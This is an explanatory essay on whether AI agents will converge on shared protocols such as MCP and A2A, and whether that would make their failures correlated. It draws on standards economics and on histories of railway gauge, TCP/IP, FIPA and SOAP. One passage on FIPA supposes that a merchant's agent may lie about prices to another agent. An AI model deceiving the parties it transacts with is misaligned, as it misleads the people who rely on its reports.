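# Will AI agents converge on shared protocols, and would convergence make them fail together?

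## What are agent protocols, and what could agents share?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to complete tasks with limited human direction, taking actions such as calling software tools. An agent protocol is a set of message formats and rules that an agent uses to exchange requests and results with other programs, including ones the agent's developers have never seen. The two best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A2A, which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

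If most agents use the same few protocols, they become easier to connect, and anyone inspecting their traffic has fewer formats to learn. Sharing protocols could also expose all of them to a single flaw. How serious that risk is depends on what the agents have in common, and a protocol is only one of the things they could share.

### Why developers want a common protocol

A language model on its own only produces text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With tools, an agent can carry out such steps itself. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query or a request to a payment service.

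Every service has its own interface. Saboo and Overholt (2026), in *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols*, describe an agent that manages a restaurant kitchen. To let it check the stock or email a supplier, a developer would normally write code for each service. A service that accepts a dozen kinds of request may need a dozen custom tools, and someone has to maintain all this code as the services change.

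Without a shared protocol, connecting N agents to M tools takes N × M separate integrations if every agent needs every tool. With one, each agent and each tool implements the protocol once, which makes N + M implementations. For 20 agents and 50 tools, that is 70 implementations instead of 1,000 integrations. Adding another tool then takes one implementation instead of 20 integrations. Similarly, 20 agents form 190 pairs, but they need only 20 implementations of a shared protocol to connect to each other.

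These figures are an upper limit, because few agents need every tool. If each of the 20 agents uses just three, hand-building takes 60 integrations and the protocol saves nothing. A protocol helps when there are many connections, or when developers can't know in advance which tools their agent will use. The savings are a strong reason to have few protocols but only a weak reason to have just one, since if everybody implemented two rival protocols, the total would be 140 integrations, still a small fraction of 1,000.

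A common message format specifies how to ask a tool for something, but not what the tool does or what its inputs mean. For example, one inventory service may count in pounds and another in crates. In ordinary software, a programmer has to handle such differences for each service. An AI agent's model can instead read a plain-language description of the tool when it needs the tool, which makes N + M achievable.

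### A tool call in MCP

For example, the kitchen agent must find out whether the restaurant is short of salmon and, if so, get a price for more.

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model and enforces permissions. A server is a program that offers tools, on the same machine or over the internet. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into the other servers.

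The exchange begins with discovery. The client sends the inventory server a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. (The client may first ask which protocol versions and features the server supports, but it can skip that step.) The host passes the descriptions to the model. The model reads them against the task, picks the tool `check_inventory`, and fills in the input. The client then sends the call, which looks roughly like this:

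```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_inventory",
    "arguments": { "item": "salmon" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries details of the client and its capabilities. The server looks up the stock and returns a result, perhaps the text "3 lb in stock", which the host passes to the model. The model uses the result to choose its next step. If the model had supplied an unusable input, such as a delivery date in the past, the server would have returned a text error message that the model could use to correct the call and try again.

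The model decides which tool to call and when. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a call, which in a specification is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The protocol also leaves the design of the user's side to whoever builds the host. Two hosts can therefore both comply with MCP even if one asks for confirmation before every call and the other never does.

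MCP names its versions by date. The current version is 2026-07-28, the one in the message above. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set March 30, 2027 as the target for releasing the next one.

### A delegated task in A2A

The salmon is low, so the restaurant's agent needs a price from a supplier. The supplier may not offer its price database to outsiders as a tool, and may instead run its own agent that answers questions and negotiates. The restaurant's agent can use A2A to communicate with that agent. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) distinguishes the protocols with a similar example, in which a restaurant manager's agent uses MCP to read its own inventory and A2A to deal with the suppliers' agents.

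In A2A the agent that delegates is the client. It starts by fetching the supplier's Agent Card, a file that the supplier publishes at a fixed path on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses at which it accepts requests, the protocol versions it supports and the way to authenticate. If the skills fit the job, the client sends a message. In A2A 1.0, the current version, a simplified one is:

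```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-1",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "Quote 10 lb of fresh salmon for tomorrow" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The supplier's agent can answer a simple question directly. For anything longer it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that the client can follow. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, goes through the possible states. A task is at first "submitted" and then "working". It may pause as "input required" or "authorization required". It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and once it has ended it accepts no further messages. (A ninth value, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder.)

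Suppose the supplier has no fresh salmon. Its agent moves the task to "input required" and asks whether frozen will do. The kitchen agent accepts in a second message that includes the task's identifier. The task returns to "working" and then moves to "completed", and the supplier's agent delivers a written quote as an artifact, A2A's term for the product of a task. The kitchen agent can track the task by checking its state at intervals, by holding a connection open for updates, or by giving the supplier's agent an address to notify.

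The client never sees how the supplier's agent arrived at the quote. As Ghumare explains, A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, plan and underlying model are hidden from the client. The agent may well have called its own MCP servers to find the price. Companies have good commercial reasons to want this privacy, but it means that a restaurant collecting quotes from three suppliers may believe it has three independent opinions when all three agents could be running on the same model. A2A doesn't require any of them to disclose which model they use.

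### The layers at which agents can be alike

We therefore learn fairly little about a group of agents from knowing that they all use MCP. Agents can be the same or different in at least six layers, and any of those layers can contain a fault.

| Layer | What it is | What a fault there could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The document that defines a protocol, in a particular version | A rule that is unsafe even when developers follow it correctly |
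| SDK | A software library that developers use so that they need not implement the protocol themselves | A coding error in the library |
| Individual server or agent | One running service to which many agents connect | An outage, or a wrong answer |
| Registry | A catalogue for finding servers or agents | A listing that leads to the wrong program |
| Underlying model | The AI model that reads descriptions and chooses actions | The same bad decision in the same situation |
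| Cloud host | The company whose computers run the server or agent | An outage of the whole platform |

Agents that agree at one layer may differ at another. For example, agents that share the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may have no code in common, though agents that share an MCP SDK necessarily share MCP. The release announcement for the current version lists separate SDKs in TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, with a Rust one in beta (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A mistake in the Python SDK need not exist in the Go SDK, even though programs that use either can exchange MCP messages without difficulty. But every SDK that faithfully follows the specification will reproduce any flaw in it.

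Even the top row of the table is less uniform than it looks. A2A 1.0 allows three message encodings, and an agent may offer only one, so two agents can comply fully with the specification and still fail to connect. Ghumare notes that an A2A 1.0 agent will also return an error to a client on version 0.3 unless its operator has arranged to serve both versions.

Agents that share a protocol need not share a registry either. MCP has an official registry, but in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) recall that companies also adopted the registry's reference software for internal projects, which produces catalogues with the same code but different contents. A2A has a standard agent card but no single global registry. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the public internet, had to combine eleven sources to find the servers because none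 covered the population adequately.

The protocol does not determine the choice of model. The MCP documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2025) limits the protocol to exchanging context and leaves open how an application uses its model. The choice of cloud host is also separate from the protocol. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer and need no cloud, while others, as Padilla describes, run on a few popular platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Render. Two servers by different developers, with different SDKs and different purposes, can go down at the same time because they rent from the same company.

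The number of agents a fault can affect depends on the layer where it occurs. Suppose all 20 agents from the earlier example use MCP, 12 through its Python SDK and eight through the TypeScript one. Five connect to the same inventory server, and 15 run on the same model. A flaw in the specification could then affect all 20 agents, an error in the Python SDK 12, an outage of the inventory server five, and a weakness of the model 15. If developers instead built every connection by hand, the risks from the specification and the SDKs would disappear, but there would be hundreds of separate pieces of code, each with its own mistakes. The 15 agents would still share a model, and the five would still depend on the same inventory.

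### Convergence and failing together

Convergence means that most agents come to use the same protocol for the same job. If agents use MCP for tools and A2A for delegation, they have converged, because the two protocols do different jobs. They would not have converged if half of them reached their tools through MCP and the other half through an incompatible rival.

Failures are correlated, whatever their cause, when they happen together more often than they would if each system failed independently. If two agents each break down on one day in 100, and do so independently, both will be down on about one day in 10,000. If both are instead down on one day in 500, their failures are correlated.

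One possible reason is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail because of one shared flaw or supplier. The 12 agents with the faulty Python SDK are an example. They need not have any contact with each other, and each would have failed even without the other 11.

Contagion is a failure that passes from one system to another through their connection. If the supplier's agent misplaces the decimal point in a price and the kitchen agent places an order based on that price, the error has spread between two programs that may share no model, SDK or host. Errors can also spread within a single agent. MCP isolates servers from each other, but their results all reach the same model, so a false statement from one server can affect the model's next call to another.

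A shared protocol can contribute to both common-cause failure and contagion. In a common-cause failure, the protocol's own rules can be the shared flaw. In contagion, the protocol may work perfectly, and the harm comes from how many systems it connects. Fixing the specification would correct a flawed rule, but it would not stop a correctly formatted message from carrying a wrong price.

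## Why do markets often settle on one standard, and when do they not?

Each company that builds agents or tools decides for itself which protocol to use, and the right choice depends on what it thinks the others will do. Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1980s, mostly with telephones, video recorders and typewriters in mind. They found that a market can settle on one standard without anyone planning it, and that in theory this standard may not be the best one available. They still disagree about how often real markets settle on an inferior one.

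### Network effects and expectations

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways this can happen. A telephone is more useful when more people own one, because there are more people to call. A computer benefits less directly, because software companies write more programs for popular machines. A common make of car is easier to get repaired.

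Agent protocols become more useful with adoption in all these ways. A2A resembles the telephone, because each new agent that accepts A2A tasks gives existing agents another one to delegate to. MCP is more like the computer. One agent gains nothing directly when another adopts MCP, but a large number of MCP agents gives companies a reason to offer MCP servers, which all those agents can use. Both protocols also become easier to work with as more developers learn to fix the problems that come up.

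In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer gets r + v(yᵉ) − p from a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, v(yᵉ) is the extra value of a network expected to have yᵉ users, and p is the price. Buyers have to rely on expectations because they choose before they know how large each network will be. Katz and Shapiro looked for outcomes in which these expectations turn out to be correct. When the products are incompatible, there can be several such outcomes for exactly the same products and costs, some with one firm making all the sales and others with several firms sharing the market. If buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so it does dominate.

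Suppose 101 developers must each choose between two free protocols. Protocol A is worth 10 on its own, protocol B is worth 12, and every other user adds 0.1. A developer who expects the other 100 to choose A gets 20 from A and only 12 from B, so they choose A. A developer who expects the others to choose B gets 22 from B and 10 from A, so they choose B. Either belief comes true if everybody holds it. All 101 would prefer that everyone use B, but a developer who expects the rest to use A has no reason to pick B.

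Compatibility removes this uncertainty. If users of every product can connect to each other, there is only one network, so it no longer matters which firm people expect to win. Katz and Shapiro proved that their model then has a single outcome, in which all firms sell the same amount.

In a second paper, from 1986, Katz and Shapiro asked what changes when somebody owns a technology. They called such an owner a sponsor if its property rights made it worthwhile to spend money on promoting the technology. If only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, that technology has an advantage and may win even if it is inferior. If both have sponsors, the advantage goes to the one that will be better in the future, and if neither does, it goes to the one that is better today.

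Anthropic and Google each started a protocol, but a foundation now hosts both, so they are closer to standards without sponsors. The original developers may still promote them to sell models or cloud services, but nobody can subsidize the first users and recover the money later by charging for the protocol. That should favor protocols that suit developers now over ones that would suit later users better. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) call this danger "excess early power", meaning that early adopters' preferences count for too much because everyone else has to follow them.

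### Arthur's model

Expectations can tip a market, but the economist Brian Arthur showed that chance can too, even if nobody thinks about the future. He set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), though the best-known version is his 1989 article.

Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters of two types, R and S, who are equally common. R-adopters naturally prefer A and S-adopters prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology is better for them at that moment and keeps it for good. The payoffs are:

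| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-adopter | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

The numbers of people who have already chosen A and B are n_A and n_B. The constants a and b measure an adopter's own taste for each technology. R adopters prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R, and S adopters prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds r to its value for R adopters and s for S adopters. When r and s are positive, the technologies have increasing returns.

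At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B, n_A − n_B, follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability. But if the lead grows beyond (b_S − a_S)/s, A's popularity outweighs the S-adopters' preference for B. From then on every adopter chooses A, and its lead can only grow. The same happens in favor of B if it gets ahead by more than (a_R − b_R)/r.

Suppose each new adopter is equally likely to prefer either of two technologies. The preferred one is worth 12 to the adopter and the other is worth 10, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. A lead of 20 adoptions adds 2, which cancels the difference in taste. If adopters choose the leader when they value the two equally, the market locks in once either technology is 20 ahead, and each is equally likely to win. Until then, each adoption raises the average squared lead by exactly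 one. The market locks in when the squared lead reaches 20 × 20 = 400, so this takes 400 adoptions on average. About half of all such markets would lock in within 300 adoptions, but about six in 100 would need more than 1,000.

A market can lock in to one standard while the shares are still close enough for the contest to look open. If lock-in happens at the 400th adoption, with 210 users on one standard and 190 on the other, every later adopter chooses the leader. After 400 more adoptions, the leader has 610 of the 800 users.

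The odds need not be even. If R-adopters felt twice as strongly, and gave up A only when B was 40 ahead, A would win two times out of three. The market would take 800 adoptions on average to settle. An observer who knew everybody's tastes could work out these odds but still couldn't name the winner in advance.

The result is also hard to undo. Once A leads by 120, it is worth 10 more than B even to an S-adopter, so a subsidy for B of less than 10 would not change any decisions. The subsidy required rises by 0.1 with each further adoption of A. A much smaller subsidy could have determined the outcome early on.

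Arthur showed that a market can settle on the worse standard in the long run even when chance plays no part. Suppose that, to every adopter, standard A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A, and standard B is worth 9 plus 0.2 for each earlier user of B. Each adopter chooses the standard that is worth more to them at the time, so the first takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 adoptions, the next person gets 20 from A and would get 9 from B. If the first 100 had taken B, that person would get 29 from B.

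Arthur's result depends on payoffs that keep rising as more people adopt a technology. If popularity makes no difference, or makes a technology worse by, for instance, driving up the price of its inputs, the two technologies share the market about equally. He added that both can survive if the gains from adoption eventually level off. This seems quite likely for tools. An agent that needs three tools gains a lot from the first thousand servers, because they may include those three, but little from the next ten thousand. Delegation is different because a restaurant has to reach its own supplier's agent, and other suppliers are no substitute.

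Farrell and Klemperer point out that adopters in Arthur's model care only about the people who came before them, which fits a technology that improves with experience better than it fits a communications network. If adopters also looked ahead, lock-in could be weaker or stronger. An adopter who is confident that others will follow may accept a temporary loss and start on the smaller network. But if everyone expects the current leader to win, a lead much smaller than 20 could be enough for lock-in. Arthur also assumed that nobody uses both technologies, which is doubtful for software.

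### Staying with a standard that everyone would leave

A market can stay on an old standard even when every company would be better off if they all switched to a new one. Suppose ten companies use a protocol that gives each of them a benefit of 1 for every company on it, including itself, so each gets 10. A new protocol would give 1.5 per company, or 15 each if all ten moved. But the first company to move would get only 1.5 until others joined it. A company gains immediately by moving only if at least four others have already moved, since the fifth would get 7.5 instead of 6.

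Users may stay with an old standard even when they would be better off if everyone switched to a new one. Economists call this excess inertia. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, argued that it can happen when a transition has to be gradual, because the first users to switch suffer most from being incompatible with the rest. They compared these users to penguins at the edge of the ice that all want fish but would rather not enter the water first, because a predator may be waiting.

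A year earlier, Farrell and Saloner had shown that the trap can disappear if the companies move in a known order and can see what the others did. The last company will move if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will move if eight have, and so on back to the first. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that real companies would rely on such a long chain of reasoning, because each has to trust all the later ones to reason correctly. Farrell and Saloner also found that if companies are unsure what the others want, talking beforehand may not solve the problem.

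A large user can do more to start a switch to a new standard. If one company ran five of the ten systems and moved them all, each would get 7.5 instead of 10 for a while. Each remaining company would then get 9 by following and 5 by staying, so it would follow regardless of what it expected the others to do. A cloud company that runs thousands of agents could start a switch this way. Growth also makes switching easier, because new users have no old standard to abandon. If the number of agents doubles in a year, today's agents will make up only half of next year's total.

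Users can also switch too readily. Newcomers who choose a new standard consider their own gain but ignore the loss to people still using the old one. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess momentum". The survival of an old standard therefore doesn't prove that the market has failed, because breaking compatibility does real harm. Farrell and Klemperer mention a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, that an incompatible improvement has to be "ten times better" to succeed.

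### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of a bad standard that nobody can leave. By Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to make his typewriter jam less often. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to match, and schools taught what employers used. The Dvorak layout, invented in 1932 and reportedly 35% faster, never caught on.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the keyboard to draw a general lesson about markets. He thought small accidents had tipped the competition between keyboard layouts toward QWERTY, such as a typing contest whose very skilled winner happened to use it. After that, typists' skills had to match the machines, and retraining was expensive.

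In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the records of typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. In 1995 they extended their doubts to other supposed cases of lock-in. In *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996, they agreed that the past influences the future but didn't find that very interesting. They thought nobody had shown the much more important claim that markets regularly stay with choices that no longer make sense. According to Farrell and Klemperer, Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a market hasn't failed if it chose QWERTY before anything better was on sale.

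Later research mostly contradicts David's view of the keyboard's quality. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) examined QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, and concluded that each was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs. Hossain and Morgan (2009) found no cases of lock-in to an inferior product in their laboratory experiments. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post, they concluded that this kind of lock-in is far more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets. That conclusion is too strong, because a laboratory market is far smaller than a real one, and Farrell and Klemperer cite other experiments in which people found it hard to coordinate on the best option.

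Farrell and Klemperer also consider beginners, who could learn Dvorak without having to unlearn QWERTY. If Dvorak were 5% better and a beginner went on to type for a fifth of their working time, it would be worth about 1% of their earnings. Beginners still learn QWERTY, so either it isn't noticeably worse or using the same keyboard as everyone else is worth at least that 1%. Farrell and Klemperer lean towards the second explanation, partly because many people believe Dvorak is better and still don't use it.

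David later answered his critics that it is hard to judge how much harm path dependence does, because that requires comparing whole histories, including ones that never happened. He is right, but the same difficulty weakens his original example, the QWERTY keyboard. QWERTY is fairly good evidence that markets keep the standards they have, but poor evidence that they choose bad ones. Keeping a standard is enough to create a risk for agents, because a protocol can be as good as any of its rivals and still have a flaw that all its users share.

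### What keeps several standards alive

Some markets never settle on one standard, partly because users need different things. In Arthur's model, the lead required for lock-in is the difference in taste divided by the value of each extra user. If the favorite technology were worth 20 more to an adopter instead of 2, the required lead would be 200, and reaching it would take an average of 40,000 adoptions. A market with 5,000 adopters would almost certainly still be divided. Arthur's real-world example is cotton spinning, where one type of machine worked well with a narrow range of cotton and another could handle a wider range. Manufacturers had access to different cotton, and both machines stayed in use into the 1920s. Farrell and Klemperer add that small networks can survive if their users mostly deal with each other.

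Needs seem fairly uniform for basic tool calls. A request to check the salmon stock has the same form as a request to look up a delivery date, and the tools' descriptions specify the differences. Specialized fields are more likely to keep their own standards. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) gives the examples of HL7 FHIR in health care and ISO 20022 in financial messaging. Hospitals' agents might well need a standard like FHIR, but they could still use MCP, because an MCP message could carry a medical record in that format.

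Several standards can also survive if it is easy to use more than one, which economists call multi-homing. Many shoppers carry two credit cards and many shops accept both, so neither card has to drive out the other. Farrell and Klemperer also mention households that kept a video recorder next to their new DVD player. Multi-homing is usually easier with software. A developer can build two protocols into one agent, just as the operator of an A2A agent can serve versions 1.0 and 0.3 side by side. In the earlier example of 20 agents and 50 tools, even supporting two protocols everywhere takes far less work than building each connection by hand. Marro and Torr expect the work to shrink further, because AI models can read the documentation of an unfamiliar interface and write the connecting code themselves.

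This undermines the assumption behind Arthur's result. If every agent supports both protocols, a company offering a tool can reach all of them through either one. It can choose the protocol it likes better, and a lead of 20 or even 2,000 doesn't matter. Excess inertia also weakens. The first of the ten companies can add the new protocol while keeping the old one, which takes some extra maintenance but keeps it in contact with the other nine.

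A second protocol may not last even if it is cheap to support. Suppose maintaining protocol B, including security reviews, costs a developer five times the yearly value of each useful tool available only through B. The developer will drop B when fewer than five such tools are left. If all agents also support A, companies without a strong preference have little reason to offer anything through B alone. Low support costs make it easier for a rival to start and for users to leave a bad standard, but the rival still has to offer something that the leader doesn't.

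Some firms profit from incompatibility. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to want it. If one network has 80 users and another has 20, connecting them gives the large firm's customers 25% more people to reach and the small firm's customers five times as many. The large firm gives up most of its advantage and gets little in return. Farrell and Klemperer cite the Bell telephone company, which refused to connect its early independent competitors. They conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

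A dominant firm needs some means of keeping others out, such as patents, secrecy or frequent changes to its interface. None of these works well with a published specification that a foundation hosts. A company could design its own protocol and require its customers to use it, but it would lose access to the tools and agents that already use the common one. It is easier to adopt the common protocol and restrict who may connect. Marro and Torr note that online platforms keep their users partly by making it hard to take data elsewhere, and that the platforms' terms of service routinely forbid automated access. An online shop could run a standard MCP server and accept requests only from its own assistant. Other companies' agents would be shut out even though they used the same protocol, and they would still share any flaw in its specification.

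## What do past standards contests predict for agents?

Earlier standards contests give some guidance on whether agents will end up with one protocol for each job or several, which theory alone can't settle. The most useful are those in which independent organizations had to choose an interface to connect with each other. Keyboards are a poor match because two people with different keyboards can still exchange letters. Railways, computer networks, web services and internet chat are closer, as are the software agents of the 1990s, which had their own protocols.

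### Railway gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. A train built for one gauge can't run on a noticeably different one, so goods have to be moved to another train wherever two gauges meet. The first North American railways opened between 1830 and 1832 with four different gauges, and by the 1860s the continent had nine regions with their own local standards (Puffert, 2000, *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*).

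Much of this variety was accidental. Many American engineers had visited the new Liverpool and Manchester Railway in England. Some copied its gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, while others concluded that any gauge around five feet would work. Most of Ohio used 4 feet 10 inches because an early railway there bought a New Jersey locomotive left over from a canceled order and built its track to fit.

Later railway lines nearly always matched the gauge of their neighbors, so each region's standard spread outward from an early line. Puffert adapted Arthur's model by simulating railways as cells on a grid, with each cell's choice of gauge depending on nearby lines instead of the total number of users. The simulations typically produced a continent divided into regions, each with a single gauge, much like the real continent. From 1855 to 1865, a train starting at an average point could reach only 17 or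 18% of the network without meeting a different gauge.

Some of the breaks in gauge were deliberate. The Erie Railroad's promoters welcomed a six-foot gauge because it would make it harder for other lines to take southern New York's traffic from them. North Carolina banned the gauge of the neighboring Southern states to steer trade toward its own ports. The Erie's managers later found that they couldn't compete for long-distance traffic on their own gauge, and they added a third rail between 1873 and 1878.

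Growing long-distance trade made the breaks in gauge too expensive. The railways first tried adapters, such as hoists that lifted each car so that workers could swap its wheels. This took only a few minutes per car, but *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) lists other drawbacks. The railways needed yards full of spare wheel sets, and the mismatched cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. Sometimes the companies that gained most from a common gauge paid others to adopt it. For instance, two American railroads covered a substantial share of the cost of a third rail across Ontario.

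The South converted last, on May 31 and June 1, 1886, when workers moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. The main Southern railroads belonged to a cartel, which let them agree on a date and keep prices high enough to recover the cost. Gross found that freight then moved from steamships to the railroads, but the cartel didn't lower its prices. One railroad's conversion cost about 1.6 times what the breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it paid for itself in less than two years. By 1890, on average, 90% of the network could be reached on a single gauge.

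The winning gauge wasn't clearly the best. Most railway engineers today would prefer a slightly wider one, though Puffert reports that they see only a small gain. It won because it was already the standard in the Northeast and much of the Midwest, where most long-distance freight began and ended.

Agents could easily go through a similar regional phase, because a company whose agents mostly deal with its own systems and a few partners needs to match only those partners. Unifying later could also be fairly cheap. The railways kept their roadbeds, the expensive part, when they unified. Similarly, a restaurant that changed protocols would keep its inventory system and replace only the layer that communicates with agents. But software adapters work much better than wheel hoists, so if they stay cheap, several protocols could coexist for longer than the gauges did.

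### TCP/IP against OSI

TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries data across the internet, had an official rival for more than a decade. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began that rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in 1977. The historian Andrew Russell recounts the contest in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013).

By the mid-1980s OSI seemed certain to beat TCP/IP. IBM and other large computer companies had invested heavily in it, and governments in Europe, North America and Asia supported it. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compatible computers from August 1990. But by the mid-1990s OSI had collapsed and TCP/IP was the global standard, about 20 years after Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published its basic design.

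OSI was slow because anyone with an interest could take part and every proposal had to pass through four stages. Computer scientists and telephone engineers disagreed about the basic method of sending data, so the committee included both methods, which made the standard larger and more complicated. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a message to an internet history mailing list, adds that OSI's decisions required unanimity, while the internet's engineers needed only a strong majority.

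Meanwhile, the US Defense Department was paying researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On January 1, 1983, the department stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to switch to stay connected. Companies could use TCP/IP for free, whereas equipment makers had to buy individual paper copies of OSI's specifications from ISO.

The usual lesson is that standards built on working code beat standards designed by committee. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) credits the internet's success to constant testing of prototypes and notes that nobody ever fully implemented some of the OSI standards. In a message to the same mailing list, Chiappa (2013) argued that TCP/IP's head start in users also mattered a great deal. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) emphasizes companies such as 3Com and Cisco, which built and sold the equipment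 that large organizations wanted. These explanations support each other, because free code attracts users, who then attract companies that sell to them.

The US government supported both TCP/IP and OSI, but it paid for working TCP/IP software and only told its agencies to buy OSI. TCP/IP's success was therefore not a case of the market beating the government. MCP and A2A resemble TCP/IP in that developers could try out software for both from the start. OSI lost even though almost every important organization had endorsed it, so a protocol shouldn't be judged by its list of supporters.

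### The agent languages of the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers hoped to build software agents that would trade and negotiate with each other, much as A2A's developers do now. They first tried a language called KQML, which came from a US military research program. In 1996, a group of companies and research organizations founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) to write a standard. *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997) explains that the founders thought some agent technologies were already mature and needed standards to be useful. FIPA attracted more than 60 members from 20 countries, according to *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE*, a history of the best-known software for building FIPA agents.

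FIPA's main specifications became standards in 2002 (Greenwood, *FIPA*, 2004) but had little success. According to the blog post *FIPA reborn* (2005), FIPA became a committee of the engineering association IEEE in June 2005 "after years of inactivity and decline".

A simplified message in FIPA's language, FIPA-ACL, would look like this:

```lisp
(inform
  :sender supplier
  :receiver kitchen
  :content "(price salmon 12)"
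  :ontology seafood)
```

The first word states what kind of act the message performs, in this case giving information. FIPA defined each act by what the agents believe and intend. To inform the kitchen agent of a price, the supplier's agent must believe that the price is correct. It must also believe that the kitchen agent doesn't already know the price, as Singh (2018) points out in *Service-Oriented Computing*. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the supplier's agent from repeating an agreed price to confirm the deal.

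A more serious problem is that nobody outside the supplier can check what its agent believes, and a merchant's agent may well have a reason to lie. Two agents could send identical messages and only one comply with the standard, because their beliefs differ. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, disagreed about much else, but all nine accepted that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems, where agents from independent companies interact.

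The last line of the message names an ontology, a formal vocabulary meant to define terms such as "price". *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) explains that the name was only a label. If the two agents didn't already share the vocabulary, FIPA had no way to reconcile their meanings.

These defects were real, but they probably weren't the main reason FIPA failed. KQML had no precise formal definitions at first, and many researchers blamed this for its split into incompatible dialects. FIPA supplied such definitions and still didn't succeed. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, give more basic reasons why agents of that period didn't catch on. Users couldn't easily tell agents what they wanted, computers were too weak, and the software for building agents didn't fit the way developers worked. Several of these writers work for Fetch.ai, which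 offers its own agent platform, so they have an interest in making the point about developers' tools. But Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, also conclude that the main obstacle was the agents themselves, which couldn't do enough to make complicated standards worth adopting.

If that is right, AI models have removed the main obstacle FIPA faced, and its failure is weak evidence against A2A. Some of FIPA's ideas have also returned. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory instruments, traces A2A's task states to FIPA's procedure for delegating work. But the problem of shared meaning remains. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found that most are good at delivering well-formed messages but do little to help agents check that they mean the same thing.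 An outsider can verify that an A2A message has the right format and that a task has the state "completed", but neither check shows whether the agent did the work properly.

### SOAP against plain web APIs

In the early 2000s, companies wanted their programs to call each other over the web, which is close to what MCP does for agents. Large software firms promoted SOAP, a protocol that wraps each request in an XML document. A companion standard, WSDL, described the operations a service offered. Other standards, known together as WS-*, added features such as security and reliable delivery.

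The alternative, REST, relies on commands that web browsers and servers already use. To look up the salmon stock, a program might send `GET /stock/salmon` and receive a few lines of text. With SOAP, it would put a named operation and its inputs in an XML envelope, then parse the envelope that came back. Tools could generate most of this, but developers still had to understand it when something went wrong.

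According to Marro and Torr, SOAP's complexity led to the move to REST, which Amazon, Google and Facebook adopted. REST became the usual choice for public web services within about a decade. SOAP survived in many banks and government departments, where its extra features were more useful and replacing old systems was expensive. REST was easier to start using, since a developer could try a service in a browser within minutes. That explains the result better than working code or the backing of large companies, which both sides had.

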